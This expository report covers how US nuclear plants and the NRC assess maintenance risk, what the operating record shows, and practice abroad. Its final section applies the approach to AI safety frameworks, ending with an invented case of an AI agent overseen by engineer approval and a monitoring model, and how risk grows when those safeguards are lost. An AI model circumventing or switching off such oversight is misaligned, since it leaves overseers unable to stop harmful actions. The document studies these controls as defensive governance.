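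### Errors that never reach the calculation

Calculating a deficit takes time, so inspectors first use a set of questions to screen out minor errors. They calculate the deficit if the plant based a decision on an error in the PRA or failed to take required precautions. For any other error, they do so only if it made the plant's risk figure too low and a correct assessment would have put the plant in a higher risk band or called for more precautions.

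The result can therefore depend on how a plant chose its bands. Suppose staff at the invented plant forget to enter diesel A's outage for three days, and the resulting deficit is 2.4e-7. If the plant sets its colours by multiples of baseline risk, the correct colour was yellow, so the inspector goes on to the calculation, which gives a green finding. If the plant sets them by ICDP, the correct colour was green, so the same error is minor. An inspector might avoid this difference by converting the multiples to ICDP, which the guidance says may be necessary.

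The screening can also dismiss a much larger error as minor. Suppose the plant correctly assesses a 20-day outage of diesel A, at an ICDP of 1.6e-6, but misses that the pump was out for four of those days. The actual ICDP is 8.0e-6, so the deficit is 6.4e-6, well inside the white range. But both ICDPs fall in the industry guide's middle band, from 1e-6 to 1e-5. If the plant's procedures call for the same precautions throughout that band, the error is minor. An inspector could perhaps treat the missing pump as an incorrect input to the PRA, which would require the calculation, but the NRC's examples handle omitted equipment through the question about bands. The NRC probably did not intend this result, since in the 2020 examples, leaving out unavailable equipment was enough by itself to make an error more than minor.

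Appendix K also does not normally apply when a plant assessed the risk by judgement alone, as many do during refuelling outages. The NRC then grades the error by qualitative criteria, unless it has good enough figures of its own.

### The NRC's own plant models

The NRC models individual plants using standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) models. Before choosing samples, inspectors can use these models to see which configurations matter most at a plant. The agency's risk analysts can use them to recalculate the risk of a configuration that the plant assessed incorrectly.

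Plant staff normally do the recalculation. According to the NRC, an inspector may ask for an independent recalculation if there are specific doubts about the plant's work. For example, the plant may have left out several systems, or used a risk monitor that does not match the PRA or cannot raise the frequency of an initiating event. The inspector gives the analyst the times each item left and returned to service, the precautions taken, and a description of any work that could have triggered an accident.

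Letting the plant correct its own figure is reasonable when someone forgot to enter a pump. It is much less useful when the fault tree is wrong, because the corrected figure comes from the same fault tree. An independent calculation can give a very different figure. After the stator drop at Arkansas Nuclear One, the NRC's first risk estimate for unit 1 was about 80 times the plant's, and its final estimate was still more than 12 times as high. Much of the disagreement was over whether operators could have restored power in time, so having independent analysts mattered as well as having an independent model.

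A SPAR model is only a partial check on the plant's PRA, because NRC analysts also rely on records of how the plant is built. If the plant's records do not make clear that two backup diesels will connect only when both are running, the NRC's model could well contain the same mistake as the plant's PRA.

### Whether the model still matches the plant

Until 2026, once the NRC had approved a risk-informed programme and perhaps inspected its introduction, inspectors sampled individual assessments but largely accepted the model behind them without checking it. This gap had led to the eight voluntary visits. The NRC's 2000 procedure left any close examination of the risk software to supplemental procedure 62709. The NRC's *Related Documents and Other Resources* describes this as an inspection for cause, used when a plant's programme appears to have major flaws, so a model that is slowly going out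 of date may not prompt one.

On 1 May 2026, the NRC issued a version of procedure 71111.13 under which two samples a year (one at Vogtle 3 and 4) should include a deeper review of how the plant controls its PRA. It took effect on 1 July. The September revision removed the fixed number after two months, and inspectors are now to do deeper reviews for "select" samples "as necessary".

In a deeper review, inspectors can compare past plant modifications with the PRA change log, check that failure data are reasonably current, and look for a backlog of unresolved problems. They can also check that upgrades to the model were peer-reviewed. The NRC advises them to favour updates to the model of record that nobody has inspected yet.

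The NRC explains the September change as a clarification that the reviews should depend on plant changes and inspection circumstances. This is partly reasonable, since a plant that has hardly changed since its last peer review may not need two deeper reviews in a year, and one that has just replaced its backup power supplies may need more. But an inspector looking for recent modifications could miss some of the errors found on the visits, such as the unmodelled check valve, which came to light when a plant replaced it like for like, and the failure data from 2016, which nobody had updated.

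Inspectors also have little time. Each visit took four people about a week, or roughly 160 hours, while the yearly budget for procedure 71111.13 at a single-reactor site is 65 to 115 hours, or about six hours a sample. Even with the fixed number, inspectors could have checked only a few items in each PRA.

### Fewer inspection hours

The new procedure is part of a wider overhaul of reactor inspections. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* puts the cut in direct inspection hours at about 40%, including earlier reforms, which would leave more than 1,200 hours a year. That figure must be per plant, since procedure 71111.13 alone takes at least 65 hours at a single-reactor site. If both figures are right, the earlier total was about 2,000 hours.

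The industry's 40% figure covers the whole programme, and the cut to any one procedure may be quite different. For maintenance risk at a single-reactor site, the current range is from 40% below the 2000 estimate to 6% above it. The NRC revised the procedure several times between the two estimates, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the 2026 overhaul.

The NRC says the May changes came from a report it made to Congress under the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear regulation. That report recommended the new sample sizes and hours, as well as the check on whether PRAs match their plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that the overhaul moves inspectors from low-value work to the issues that matter most for safety. It also points out that every operating plant keeps at least two full-time resident inspectors, who can go anywhere on site.

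The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, has strongly supported the Maintenance Rule. Lochbaum (2016) called it "the best thing the NRC has done during my nearly 40-year career" in a post on the group's blog, *NRC’s Nuclear Maintenance Rule*. Lochbaum was praising the parts that make plants look for a common problem behind separate equipment failures, and did not discuss the risk assessments that paragraph (a)(4) requires.

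In a review of the NRC's work in 2010, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) complained that inspectors who found a broken device or a faulty test result too often dealt only with that problem instead of examining the owner's failure behind it. The review predates the 2026 cuts, but the complaint applies to risk assessments as well. A pump missing from an assessment may be one operator's slip, or it may mean that the plant's software has no entry for that pump. Finding out takes a deeper review, which inspectors can now skip and still complete their minimum samples for the year.

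## What the operating record shows

American power reactors have had no core-damage accident since Three Mile Island in 1979, but this is weak evidence that daily risk assessment has made them safer. From 1992 to 2025, about a hundred reactors accumulated some 3,400 reactor-years. If their true CDF was 1e-4 a year throughout, the chance of no core-damage accident in that period was 71%, and if it was 2e-5, the chance was 93%. If the two figures were equally likely to begin with, the accident-free record raises the probability of the lower one only from 50% to 57%.

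The argument therefore has to rely on more common events, such as unplanned shutdowns, and on the calculated CDF. But the calculated CDF comes from the same models whose usefulness is in question.

### Measured and calculated improvements

Most of the early figures come from two EPRI papers. Gaertner and True wrote the first in 2001, and Markley (2001) forwarded it to the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in *Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper*. The second, *Safety and Operational Benefits of Risk-Informed Initiatives* (Gaertner, Canavan and True, 2008), extended the CDF series to 2005. The capacity factors for 1992 and 2000 are federal statistics. Capacity factor is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce running at full power all the time.

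| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | About 71% in 1992 | About 88% in 2000, 91% in 2025 | Measured output |
| Scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) per reactor | 1992 level | Less than a quarter of that in 2000 | Count |
| Significant events per reactor | 1992 level | A tenth of that in 2000, or 0.03 a year | Count of events reported to the NRC |
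| Average CDF per year | Just under 1e-4 in 1992 | 3.2e-5 in 2000, 2.0e-5 in 2005 | Calculation from plants' PRAs |

The fall in scrams is probably the best direct evidence of a safety improvement, because each scram is an initiating event that makes the plant rely on its heat-removal equipment. Capacity factor is mainly an economic measure. A plant can raise it by fixing unreliable pumps, but also by putting off an inspection that needs a shutdown.

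Most of the rise in capacity factor came before 2000, and NukeWorker's *Nuclear Industry Statistics & Outage Benchmarks*, the source of the 2025 figure, reports 13 years at or above 90%. Outage lengths have also changed little recently. Refuelling outages averaged 38 days in 2022 and 35 days in 2023 up to 3 October, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2023). *Fall 2025 recap* (Core Content, 2026), a trade forum post, gives an average of 36.4 days for autumn 2025, compared with the 29.4 that utilities had planned and an autumn average of 38.4 since 1999. A 36-day outage every 18 months keeps a reactor offline nearly 7% of the time, so refuelling now accounts for most of plants' lost output.

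Recent counts of unplanned outages are harder to interpret. S&P Global (2024), citing the EIA, reported 55 in 2023 and 39 in 2024 up to 21 October. The forum post lists 38 forced outages in the autumn 2025 season alone, so its definition is probably broader.

The NRC's assessments for 2025 were also favourable, with 90 of the 95 operating reactors in the top category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). But the NRC grades many of the inspection findings behind these ratings by calculated risk, so the ratings are not an independent check on the risk models.

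### How much of the fall in calculated risk is real

The average CDF could have fallen because plants changed, because their equipment failed less often, or because analysts replaced crude assumptions with better ones. Only the first two reduce the actual risk. Gaertner and True attribute the sharp initial drop to changes that plants made after the studies they completed by 1992. Two of the largest reductions came from dealing with floods that could have disabled both trains of safety equipment and from providing another way to cool an important safety system. These changes were real improvements, but plants found the weaknesses through one-off studies and didn't need risk monitors to do so.

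Gaertner and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better modelling. They took the NRC's 1989 model of Peach Bottom unit 2 and replaced its data on failures and initiating events with newer industry figures. They did not account for changes in hardware or procedures. The CDF fell by a factor of about four. The contribution from loss of grid power halved, that from one common type of reactor trip fell by a factor of 16, and that from relief valves opening by mistake fell by a factor of 50. They concluded that actual performance explains much of the fall in CDF.

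This is useful evidence that the improvement is partly real, but it comes from one plant. If better data explained a fourfold fall at every plant, all the flood protection, extra cooling and modelling changes together would account for only a further factor of about 1.2 in the fleet's nearly fivefold fall, which seems too little. Some of the new data are also estimates. The contribution from large breaks in the coolant pipes fell by a factor of 14, but no American power reactor has ever had such a break, so any part of the drop that comes from a lower estimated break frequency reflects a change of opinion rather than fewer observed breaks.

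The average also covers only accidents that start inside the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists called plants' risk results unrealistic, partly because they covered damage to the reactor core but left out the irradiated fuel in storage pools. Its critique predates the later data in both EPRI papers.

Configuration management could have produced only a small part of the fall in average CDF. For the invented plant with two diesels and a turbine-driven pump, the CDF is 6.35e-6 a year with no maintenance and 7.2e-6 with average maintenance, so eliminating all maintenance risk would cut the average by only 12%. A risk monitor is more valuable for preventing bad combinations of outages. Three days a year with diesel A and the pump out together would add 5.0e-6, more than two thirds of the plant's average yearly risk. But combinations that planners avoid don't appear in the industry's statistics,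 and nobody knows how many they would have allowed without the software.

### What else changed in the same years

Gaertner and True plotted falling CDF alongside falling scram rates and rising capacity factors. Markley, an engineer on the advisory committee's staff, observed that the paper "appears to promote the notion" of a direct link between using risk information and better performance. EPRI still makes the case in much the same way. Ferrante (2026), in *History of RIDM in the United States, Challenges and Solutions*, plots capacity factor and CDF together and calls effective risk-informed decision-making "intrinsically connected" to safety improvements. Weglian says the Maintenance Rule and on-line maintenance (maintenance done while the reactor is at power) together led to better equipment, fewer unplanned outages and shorter refuelling.

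*Maintenance Rule Status, Results, and Lessons Learned* (Callan, 1997) explains that the NRC wrote the Maintenance Rule partly because ordinary equipment outside the safety systems had caused many scrams and other disturbances in the 1980s. Requiring plants to track failures of that equipment could plausibly reduce scrams. Calculating the risk of an outage, by contrast, does not make a feedwater pump less likely to fail, though it may persuade someone to repair the pump sooner.

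The timing also makes it hard to credit the rule with all of the improvement. It took effect in July 1996, and the NRC's first 18 inspections found that some plants had left most of the work until the final year. Many plants had also set the same number of allowable failures for every system, however often it ran. Two failures per cycle would be a 2% failure rate for a pump that started 100 times, but 20% for one that started ten times. The requirement to assess risk before maintenance took effect in November 2000, when scrams had already fallen by more than three quarters from their 1992 level. Plants had been doing these assessments voluntarily before then, so the assessments may have contributed to the decline.

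Plants were under other pressures to improve. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island, inspects plants and lets executives see how theirs compare with others. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few large companies bought reactors from utilities that had owned only one or two. The new owners could spread good practice across a fleet. Many earned money only when their reactors ran, so they had a strong financial reason to replace unreliable pumps and shorten outages, whatever the NRC required.

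The Maintenance Rule applied to every plant from the same date, so there are no exempt plants to compare with. Researchers could still compare plants that adopted risk monitors early with similar plants that adopted them late, or plants in competitive markets with plants where state regulators set revenue. Gaertner and colleagues make neither comparison, and their figures are consistent with either a large or a small benefit from daily risk assessment.

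### The dispute over maintenance at power

Critics suspect that risk monitors mainly serve to justify moving maintenance out of refuelling outages so that plants can sell more electricity. Plants do have a financial motive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth about $1 million at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour. In an undated report on component testing, EPRI describes running 85% to 95% of the time as "the primary goal of plant management".

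Gaertner and colleagues openly acknowledge the economic benefit. Many plants used their PRAs to justify extending the completion time for a diesel generator from three days to 14, which let them overhaul it at power and shorten the outage by several days. Equipment often spends more time out of service as a result, but Gaertner and colleagues say that controls on the rest of the plant offset this. They also say that outages with less work are simpler and safer, and that crews maintain equipment better when they have more time.

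Both sides can cite the South Texas Project. After one of unit 2's diesels failed catastrophically, the plant had to have some replacement parts made because they were obsolete. The NRC granted an emergency extension, and the reactor ran at full power for 99 more days. Staff suspended planned maintenance and brought in temporary diesels, which they did not count in the risk calculation. At the illustrative price above, the electricity from a 1,000-megawatt reactor over that time would be worth about $95 million. The precautions were substantial, but it is hard to believe that the money played no part in the decision.

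Whether a job is safer at power depends on when crews would otherwise do it. Suppose the invented plant's diesel A needs a ten-day overhaul every 18 months. Taking it out of service at power raises the CDF by 2.9e-5 per year. Assume that during an outage the increase is 3e-4 per year at mid-loop and 1e-5 per year when the refuelling cavity is flooded.

| Timing of the overhaul | Calculation | Added core damage probability |
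|---|---|---|
| At power | 2.94e-5 × 10/365 | 8.1e-7 |
| During an outage, with one day at mid-loop | (3e-4 × 1 + 1e-5 × 9)/365 | 1.1e-6 |
| During an outage, with the cavity flooded throughout | 1e-5 × 10/365 | 2.7e-7 |

Moving the overhaul to power operation reduces the risk by about a quarter if the work would otherwise overlap with mid-loop, but triples the risk if planners can fit it into the flooded period. The comparison with mid-loop is fair for the 1990s, when diesel or switchyard work often coincided with low water levels. It would be misleading for a plant that already keeps both diesels available at mid-loop.

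Better maintenance could make up for the extra risk. Doing the overhaul at power adds 5.3e-7 per 18-month cycle compared with doing it while the cavity is flooded. To offset this, the less hurried work would have to cut diesel A's independent failure probability from 2% to about 0.8%. An improvement that large is possible for a badly maintained diesel but seems unlikely for one that is already reliable.

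Plants could settle much of the dispute by publishing the risk each job they moved would have posed during shutdown, at the time they would otherwise have done it, and the equipment's failure rate before and after the move. Capacity factors and average core damage frequency cannot substitute for either figure. The financial motive doesn't settle the dispute, because a profitable change can still make a plant safer.

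### Precursors and hidden diesel failures

The NRC also looks for accident precursors, which are events or faults that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage. Analysts screen the reports that plants must send after certain events and calculate the risk of the serious ones. Faulty equipment counts as a precursor if it adds at least 1e-6 to the probability of core damage. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, found ten precursors in 2024 and 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began.

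Precursor counts are based on real events, but analysts use a model to decide which events qualify. If they gave plants credit for an extra backup pump, some of the same events would drop below the threshold.

Hunter found no statistically significant trend in the overall rate during the decade, and takes the lack of any increase as a sign that plants' risk management works. Hunter also sees no sign that risk-informed programmes are together raising risk. These findings are reassuring, but 74 precursors are too few to reveal a moderate increase. If 28 had occurred in the first five years and 46 in the last five, the rise of more than 60% would have been barely distinguishable from chance. Two events, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the decade's total precursor risk, so one more or one fewer such event would change that total considerably.

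Diesel generators are the least encouraging part of the record. In the three years to 2024, 16 precursors involved diesel failures, matching the highest three-year total, set from 1990 to 1992 when more reactors were running. The ten-year trend is not statistically significant, and the cause could be ageing parts, poor procedures or chance. Still, plants now overhaul diesels, among other machines, at power, and these failures cast some doubt on the claim that doing so improves equipment.

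They also show that daily risk assessment can miss undetected faults. Six of the ten precursors in 2024 came from faults affecting diesels, and the NRC judged that these faults had lasted between 93 and 274 days. Staff presumably did not know about them for most of that time, so a risk monitor would have treated the diesels as available. A 24-hour test revealed one of the faults, at Waterford in Louisiana.

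At the invented plant, a diesel generator failure that went undetected for 93 days would add 7.5e-6 to the core damage probability, about 31 times as much as a planned three-day outage. A risk monitor would calculate the risk of the planned outage precisely but miss the hidden failure. An outage can also coincide with failures elsewhere. In 1993, a diesel generator and the turbine-driven feedwater pump at South Texas failed while another diesel generator was in maintenance.

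### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles on top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel beside one of them. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, and water leaking from the nozzle had corroded through about six inches of the vessel head. Only the stainless-steel lining, about three eighths of an inch thick, had been holding in the water at full pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant through the hole. The plant stayed shut for two years.

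A risk monitor could not have given warning, because its daily inputs do not include the condition of the vessel head. A PRA usually represents a break in the reactor's pressure boundary as an initiating event, with a fixed frequency based on industry-wide estimates. The data operators enter during a shift do not change that frequency.

Suppose that in the invented plant's model, a break of this size occurs once in 10,000 years and has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to core damage. Such breaks contribute 1e-6 a year to the CDF. If corrosion raised the chance of a break to 1 in 10 a year, the real CDF would be about 1e-3, but the monitor would still show 6.35e-6 and a green status.

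Davis-Besse had warning signs. Boric acid and rust clogged the filters of radiation monitors inside the containment, and acid coated the air coolers. Crews repeatedly changed the filters and cleaned the coolers. A configuration model would show each of these jobs as a brief outage of minor equipment, if at all. To find the problem, someone had to ask where the acid was coming from, then clean the vessel head and inspect the metal.

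The NRC had wanted plants with vulnerable nozzles to inspect them by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until mid-February 2002, partly because of an estimate of the risk from cracked nozzles. The estimate did not include corrosion of the reactor vessel head, so fresh failure data or a faster risk monitor would not have corrected it. For the stator drop at Arkansas Nuclear One, by contrast, analysts could at least have represented the danger by assuming that the load would fall.

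### Use in other countries

All 22 countries that answered the Nuclear Energy Agency's latest survey on probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), completed in 2025, reported that its role was growing (Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith, 2026, *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*). *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports from the same survey that many regulators now require plants to keep a living PSA. These results show how widely living PSA has spread, but not whether plants that use it have fewer accidents or equipment failures.

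Countries differ on how much weight to give numerical risk estimates. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden have set no numerical risk criteria. Britain, where plants were still using risk monitors in 2022, has targets that guide decisions but are not strict limits. These targets cover the risk to people rather than core damage frequency. For example, the regulator's basic level for the risk of death to someone off the site is 1e-4 a year, and its objective is 1e-6.

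The Netherlands limits the risk at each moment. Its instantaneous CDF must never exceed 1e-4 a year, a tenth of the level at which the American guide advises caution. With diesel A out, the invented plant's CDF of 3.6e-5 would be within this limit. With the pump out too, it would be 6.2e-4, so the plant could not enter that configuration even for an hour. (The invented plant could not operate there anyway, because the yearly limit is 1e-6.)

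China has introduced a trial policy on configuration risk management, and the third Qinshan plant has its own risk monitor, according to the *Review on the Application of Living PSA in Nuclear Power*. *Tianwan Nuclear Power Plant Units 1-4 Configuration Risk Management Application* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme covering four more reactors. *The application study of preventive maintenance during normal operation* (Kim, Lee and Shin, 2024) examines planned maintenance at power for Korea's APR1400 reactors.

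Japan has been much more reluctant to allow such work. Yoshida, Kawaguchi and Sakuramoto (2024), in *Domestic Trends Toward the Introduction of On-Line Maintenance*, explain that, in principle, plants may take equipment covered by their technical specifications out of service for maintenance at power only when it is unavoidable, for instance when a machine shows signs of deterioration. Utility executives raised the issue with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in October 2023, and working-level talks began in February 2024. The plan was to start on-line maintenance in fiscal 2025 or later, once the NRA had revised its criteria and plants had changed their specifications.

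The utilities argue that spreading maintenance work over the year would improve its quality and prevent breakdowns, making plants safer. They also want to run their reactors more of the time. The NRA lists wider use of on-line maintenance and better repair deadlines among the licensees' motives for joint work on risk assessment.

Yoshida and colleagues work for the electricity industry's research institute, which wrote the guideline for the new practice. The guideline's limits on added core damage probability closely resemble the American ones, with a lowest band that ends at 1e-6, but two other rules are stricter. A system's total time out of service during an operating cycle must not exceed its completion time. Crews may work on several systems at once only if the risk is in the lowest band, the work stays within one safety train, and the specifications would not require a shutdown.

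With a three-day completion time, the invented plant could take diesel A out of service for only three days per cycle under the Japanese guideline, which would add a probability of 2.4e-7. An American plant could do the same job every month. The guideline would also rule out taking diesel A and the pump out together for three days, because the added probability of 5.0e-6 is well above the lowest band. Some American plants could schedule that outage.

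Japan's late start gives researchers an opportunity they never had in the United States. Each plant is to begin when it has changed its own specifications, so some will start before others. If utilities record equipment failures, outage risk and unplanned shutdowns in the same way at every plant, researchers could compare plants that have started with those that have not.

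## What the practice offers for AI systems in use

Developers of large AI models usually assess a model's risks before releasing it. They then retrain it, give it new tools, adjust its filters and let customers connect it to other software, so the assessment goes out of date much as a fixed PRA does. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep these assessments current, and some developers have promised regular updates. But no company seems to have published a working equivalent of a risk monitor, which would let staff check whether they could safely switch off a particular safeguard at a given time.

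### Proposals for keeping an assessment current

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a PRA for general-purpose AI, borrowing from nuclear power and other industries. Assessors start with a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances (what it has access to and can act on). They trace how each could lead to harm in society, then work backwards from potential harms to the features that would make them possible. Because failure records are scarce, assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down the assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

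This is closer to the Reactor Safety Study than to a living PRA. The assessors alternate between theory and test results within a single assessment. Someone has to revisit the work when the system changes, and the written assumptions would at least give that person a place to start.

An earlier proposal, *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024), was mainly about keeping safety cases up to date. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Cârlan and colleagues wanted software to link the claims in a safety case to measured indicators, so that a change in an indicator would prompt a review of the claim linked to it. They took the idea from self-driving cars, not from nuclear plants.

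SaferAI, a research organisation, published a set of quantitative methods in December 2025. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that AI researchers often build accident scenarios and estimate probabilities in separate projects. They reviewed fault trees, event trees and other established techniques, and recommended firm guarantees against unacceptable outcomes and probabilities for everything else. Heysham's ESSM similarly combined fixed rules with a calculation.

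*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out how to make the estimates, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray et al., 2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. Analysts first estimate the risk of an attack by people who have little or no help from AI. They then choose indicators of how much AI would help, in this case scores on two tests of hacking skill. Experts estimate how a given score would change each factor in the risk, such as the number of attackers or the chance of completing a step. A simulation combines these estimates into a range for the total harm.

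Analysts can enter a new AI model's test scores and recalculate, which is one feature the method shares with a living model. The link between score and harm is the weak part. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated it for one scenario. To extend this work, the researchers experimented with estimates from language models, which one expert checked for implausible values. Test scores also become less useful as models approach full marks, because further gains in ability barely change the scores.

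Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts about what these methods still lack, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models describe one likely attack against one set of defences at a single point in time. Participants did not agree on how often to update the models, but generally thought that updates should follow real changes, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, and not only a fixed schedule. They also wanted developers to keep a register of every assumption, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. Such a register might have helped the nuclear plants that NRC staff visited, where at least one gap in a fault tree came from an assumption nobody had justified in writing.

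Jackson and colleagues also summarise an earlier proposal for a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which the probability of each event depends on the ones leading to it. The network includes defences as well as threats, so an analyst could in principle set a defence to "off" and recalculate, as a risk monitor does with a diesel generator. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to supply most of them by judgement.

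Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose the most automated scheme. Their software would predict how an AI system will behave, measure its departures from the prediction, and use them to update estimates of the risk from the system's data, hardware and models. It would then adjust the use of each to keep total risk within a fixed budget. The support so far is an illustrative example and mathematical guarantees that hold under stated assumptions.

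CENTRY treats total risk as approximately the sum of its three parts. This is convenient, but it leaves out that two losses together can add far more risk than the same losses apart, which is the effect that makes risk monitors worth having. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that components interact and say analysts could add terms for this, but someone would first have to work out which interactions matter.

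Wisakanto and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues cite nuclear practice directly, and the workshop paper cites the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as a particular inspiration. The SaferAI papers draw more generally on safety-critical industries. Banerjee and Raju review work on AI monitoring, Bayesian methods and risk-management standards, but not nuclear risk monitors. Even the two papers that cite nuclear practice focus mainly on how analysts build a PRA, and much less on how a plant uses one in daily operation.

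### What developers must update, and when

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign as a way of meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act, has the most detailed update rules. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to write a report on each of their most advanced models before putting it on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report.

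| Document | Fixed interval | Reasons for an earlier update or review |
|---|---|---|
| EU code: report on one of a company's most capable models | Six months, unless the model has not changed or another exemption applies | New abilities, tools or uses; serious incidents or near misses; signs that the assessment was wrong |
| EU code: review of the company's whole safety framework | 12 months | Weakened safeguards; incidents; a material change in how it develops models |
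| Anthropic: report on the risks of its models | Three to six months | Separate analysis of a significantly more capable public model, or of an internal one that poses significantly greater risks |

These intervals are much shorter than the three or four years that some American nuclear plants may leave between PRA updates, which makes sense for a technology that changes much faster. Like the Maintenance Rule, the code also requires assessment before a change. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated report, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

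The code allows companies "a reasonable amount of time" to make an update after an unplanned change, while a nuclear plant with calculated repair deadlines has at most 12 hours. The code's examples of reasons to update a model's report also omit the loss of a safeguard, although its reasons to review the company's framework include weakened safeguards. A company could close this gap by listing the loss of particular safeguards among the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The code already calls for a safety margin in case someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts safeguards.

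Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. The version that took effect in July also commits it to reporting noteworthy departures, including temporary ones, from the safeguards described in the last report. It would generally report these in the next one. This resembles Nordic risk follow-up, in which analysts work out afterwards what risk a plant ran, and the company could learn a good deal from it. But reporting of this kind does not provide a risk assessment before someone switches off a safeguard.

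The policy also calls for a strong attempt to ensure that changes do not significantly increase risk, but only for ongoing changes "as opposed to temporary" ones. Nuclear experience suggests that exempting temporary changes is a mistake, since a few days in a bad plant configuration can add much of a year's risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few areas of dangerous capability, including biology and chemistry. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company reports separately on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and on the model's safeguards. An assessment of a configuration would need both reports. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it internally. Of the measures in these documents, this is the closest to a nuclear plant's risk check before maintenance, though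 it applies when a new model is introduced, not when a safeguard is later lost.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. This rule is easy to follow and hard to argue with, but a new tool or permission that a customer gave the model after release would not trigger a new evaluation.

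Two of these companies also allow themselves to take competitors into account. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Anthropic may argue that its own models add little to the risk that other companies already impose, and promises to say so openly if the absolute risk is high. A nuclear utility can't raise its limit on core damage frequency because another plant is worse. When companies measure their risk against the rest of the industry's, each company's addition looks smaller as the whole industry becomes more dangerous, which is the opposite fault to that of the multiples of baseline described earlier.

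### Who checks the assessment

Anthropic plans to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review will not judge whether the resulting decisions were right. Such a review can miss a lot. The plants the NRC visited had sound procedures, but one plant's model left out a controller that the plant's backup power depended on.

A second kind of review covers the substance. Anthropic must have outside experts comment publicly on a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits information important to judging the risk. Anthropic's trustees can also ask for a review at other times. The EU code gives independent evaluators access to released models, generally including the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can use that version to estimate what would happen if the safeguards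 failed.

Jackson and colleagues report support for a stricter separation, in which no organisation audits a developer it also provides services to. They also report doubts about whether the field has enough people and money to keep its models current. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

### Matching the parts

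The nuclear terms have reasonably natural counterparts in AI.

| Nuclear plant | AI system in use |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, with its tools, permissions and working safeguards |
| Equipment out of service | A safeguard that someone has switched off or that has failed |
| Model of record | The current risk report or safety case |
| PRA configuration control | Update triggers, version numbers and a log of changes |
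| Risk management actions | Narrower permissions, extra human review, a pause in some uses |
| Completion time | A deadline for restoring the safeguard |
| Incremental core damage probability (ICDP) | Extra risk per task, multiplied by the number of tasks |

The first row matters most, because developers often discuss risk as a property of the model. The same model may be fairly harmless when it answers questions in a chat window but much more dangerous when it can run commands on a company's servers. The EU code applies to models, but it tells companies to consider the software around them and the computing power available for each task. To assess configurations, a developer would need a current record of the software and computing power in each deployment, some of which customers control.

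Version control is the easiest part of the practice to copy. The EU code requires every updated report to include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. The most obvious gap is the lack of restoration deadlines. The code and Anthropic's policy both set deadlines for producing reports, but neither appears to set one for repairing a safeguard.

A reactor's risk builds up with time, so the ICDP measures exposure in days. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, might run twenty commands in a quiet hour and thousands in a busy one, so tasks or commands would be a better measure of its accumulated exposure than hours.

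The analogy is also weaker here than the table suggests. If no accident happens while a diesel generator is out of service, the added risk ends when staff return it to service. But if someone steals an AI model while a security control is down, staff cannot undo the theft by repairing the control.

### An illustration: two safeguards lost together

This case is invented, and its colours are judgements, not calculated results. A company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. Sometimes the agent can only read the company's live systems, and sometimes it can change them. Two safeguards could stop a harmful command. An engineer has to approve each command that would change a live system, and a monitor (a second AI model) reads the agent's commands and can halt them.

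| Safeguards working | Agent can only read | Agent can change live systems |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitor | Green | Green |
| Approval only | Green | Yellow |
| Monitor only | Green | Yellow |
| Neither | Yellow | Red |

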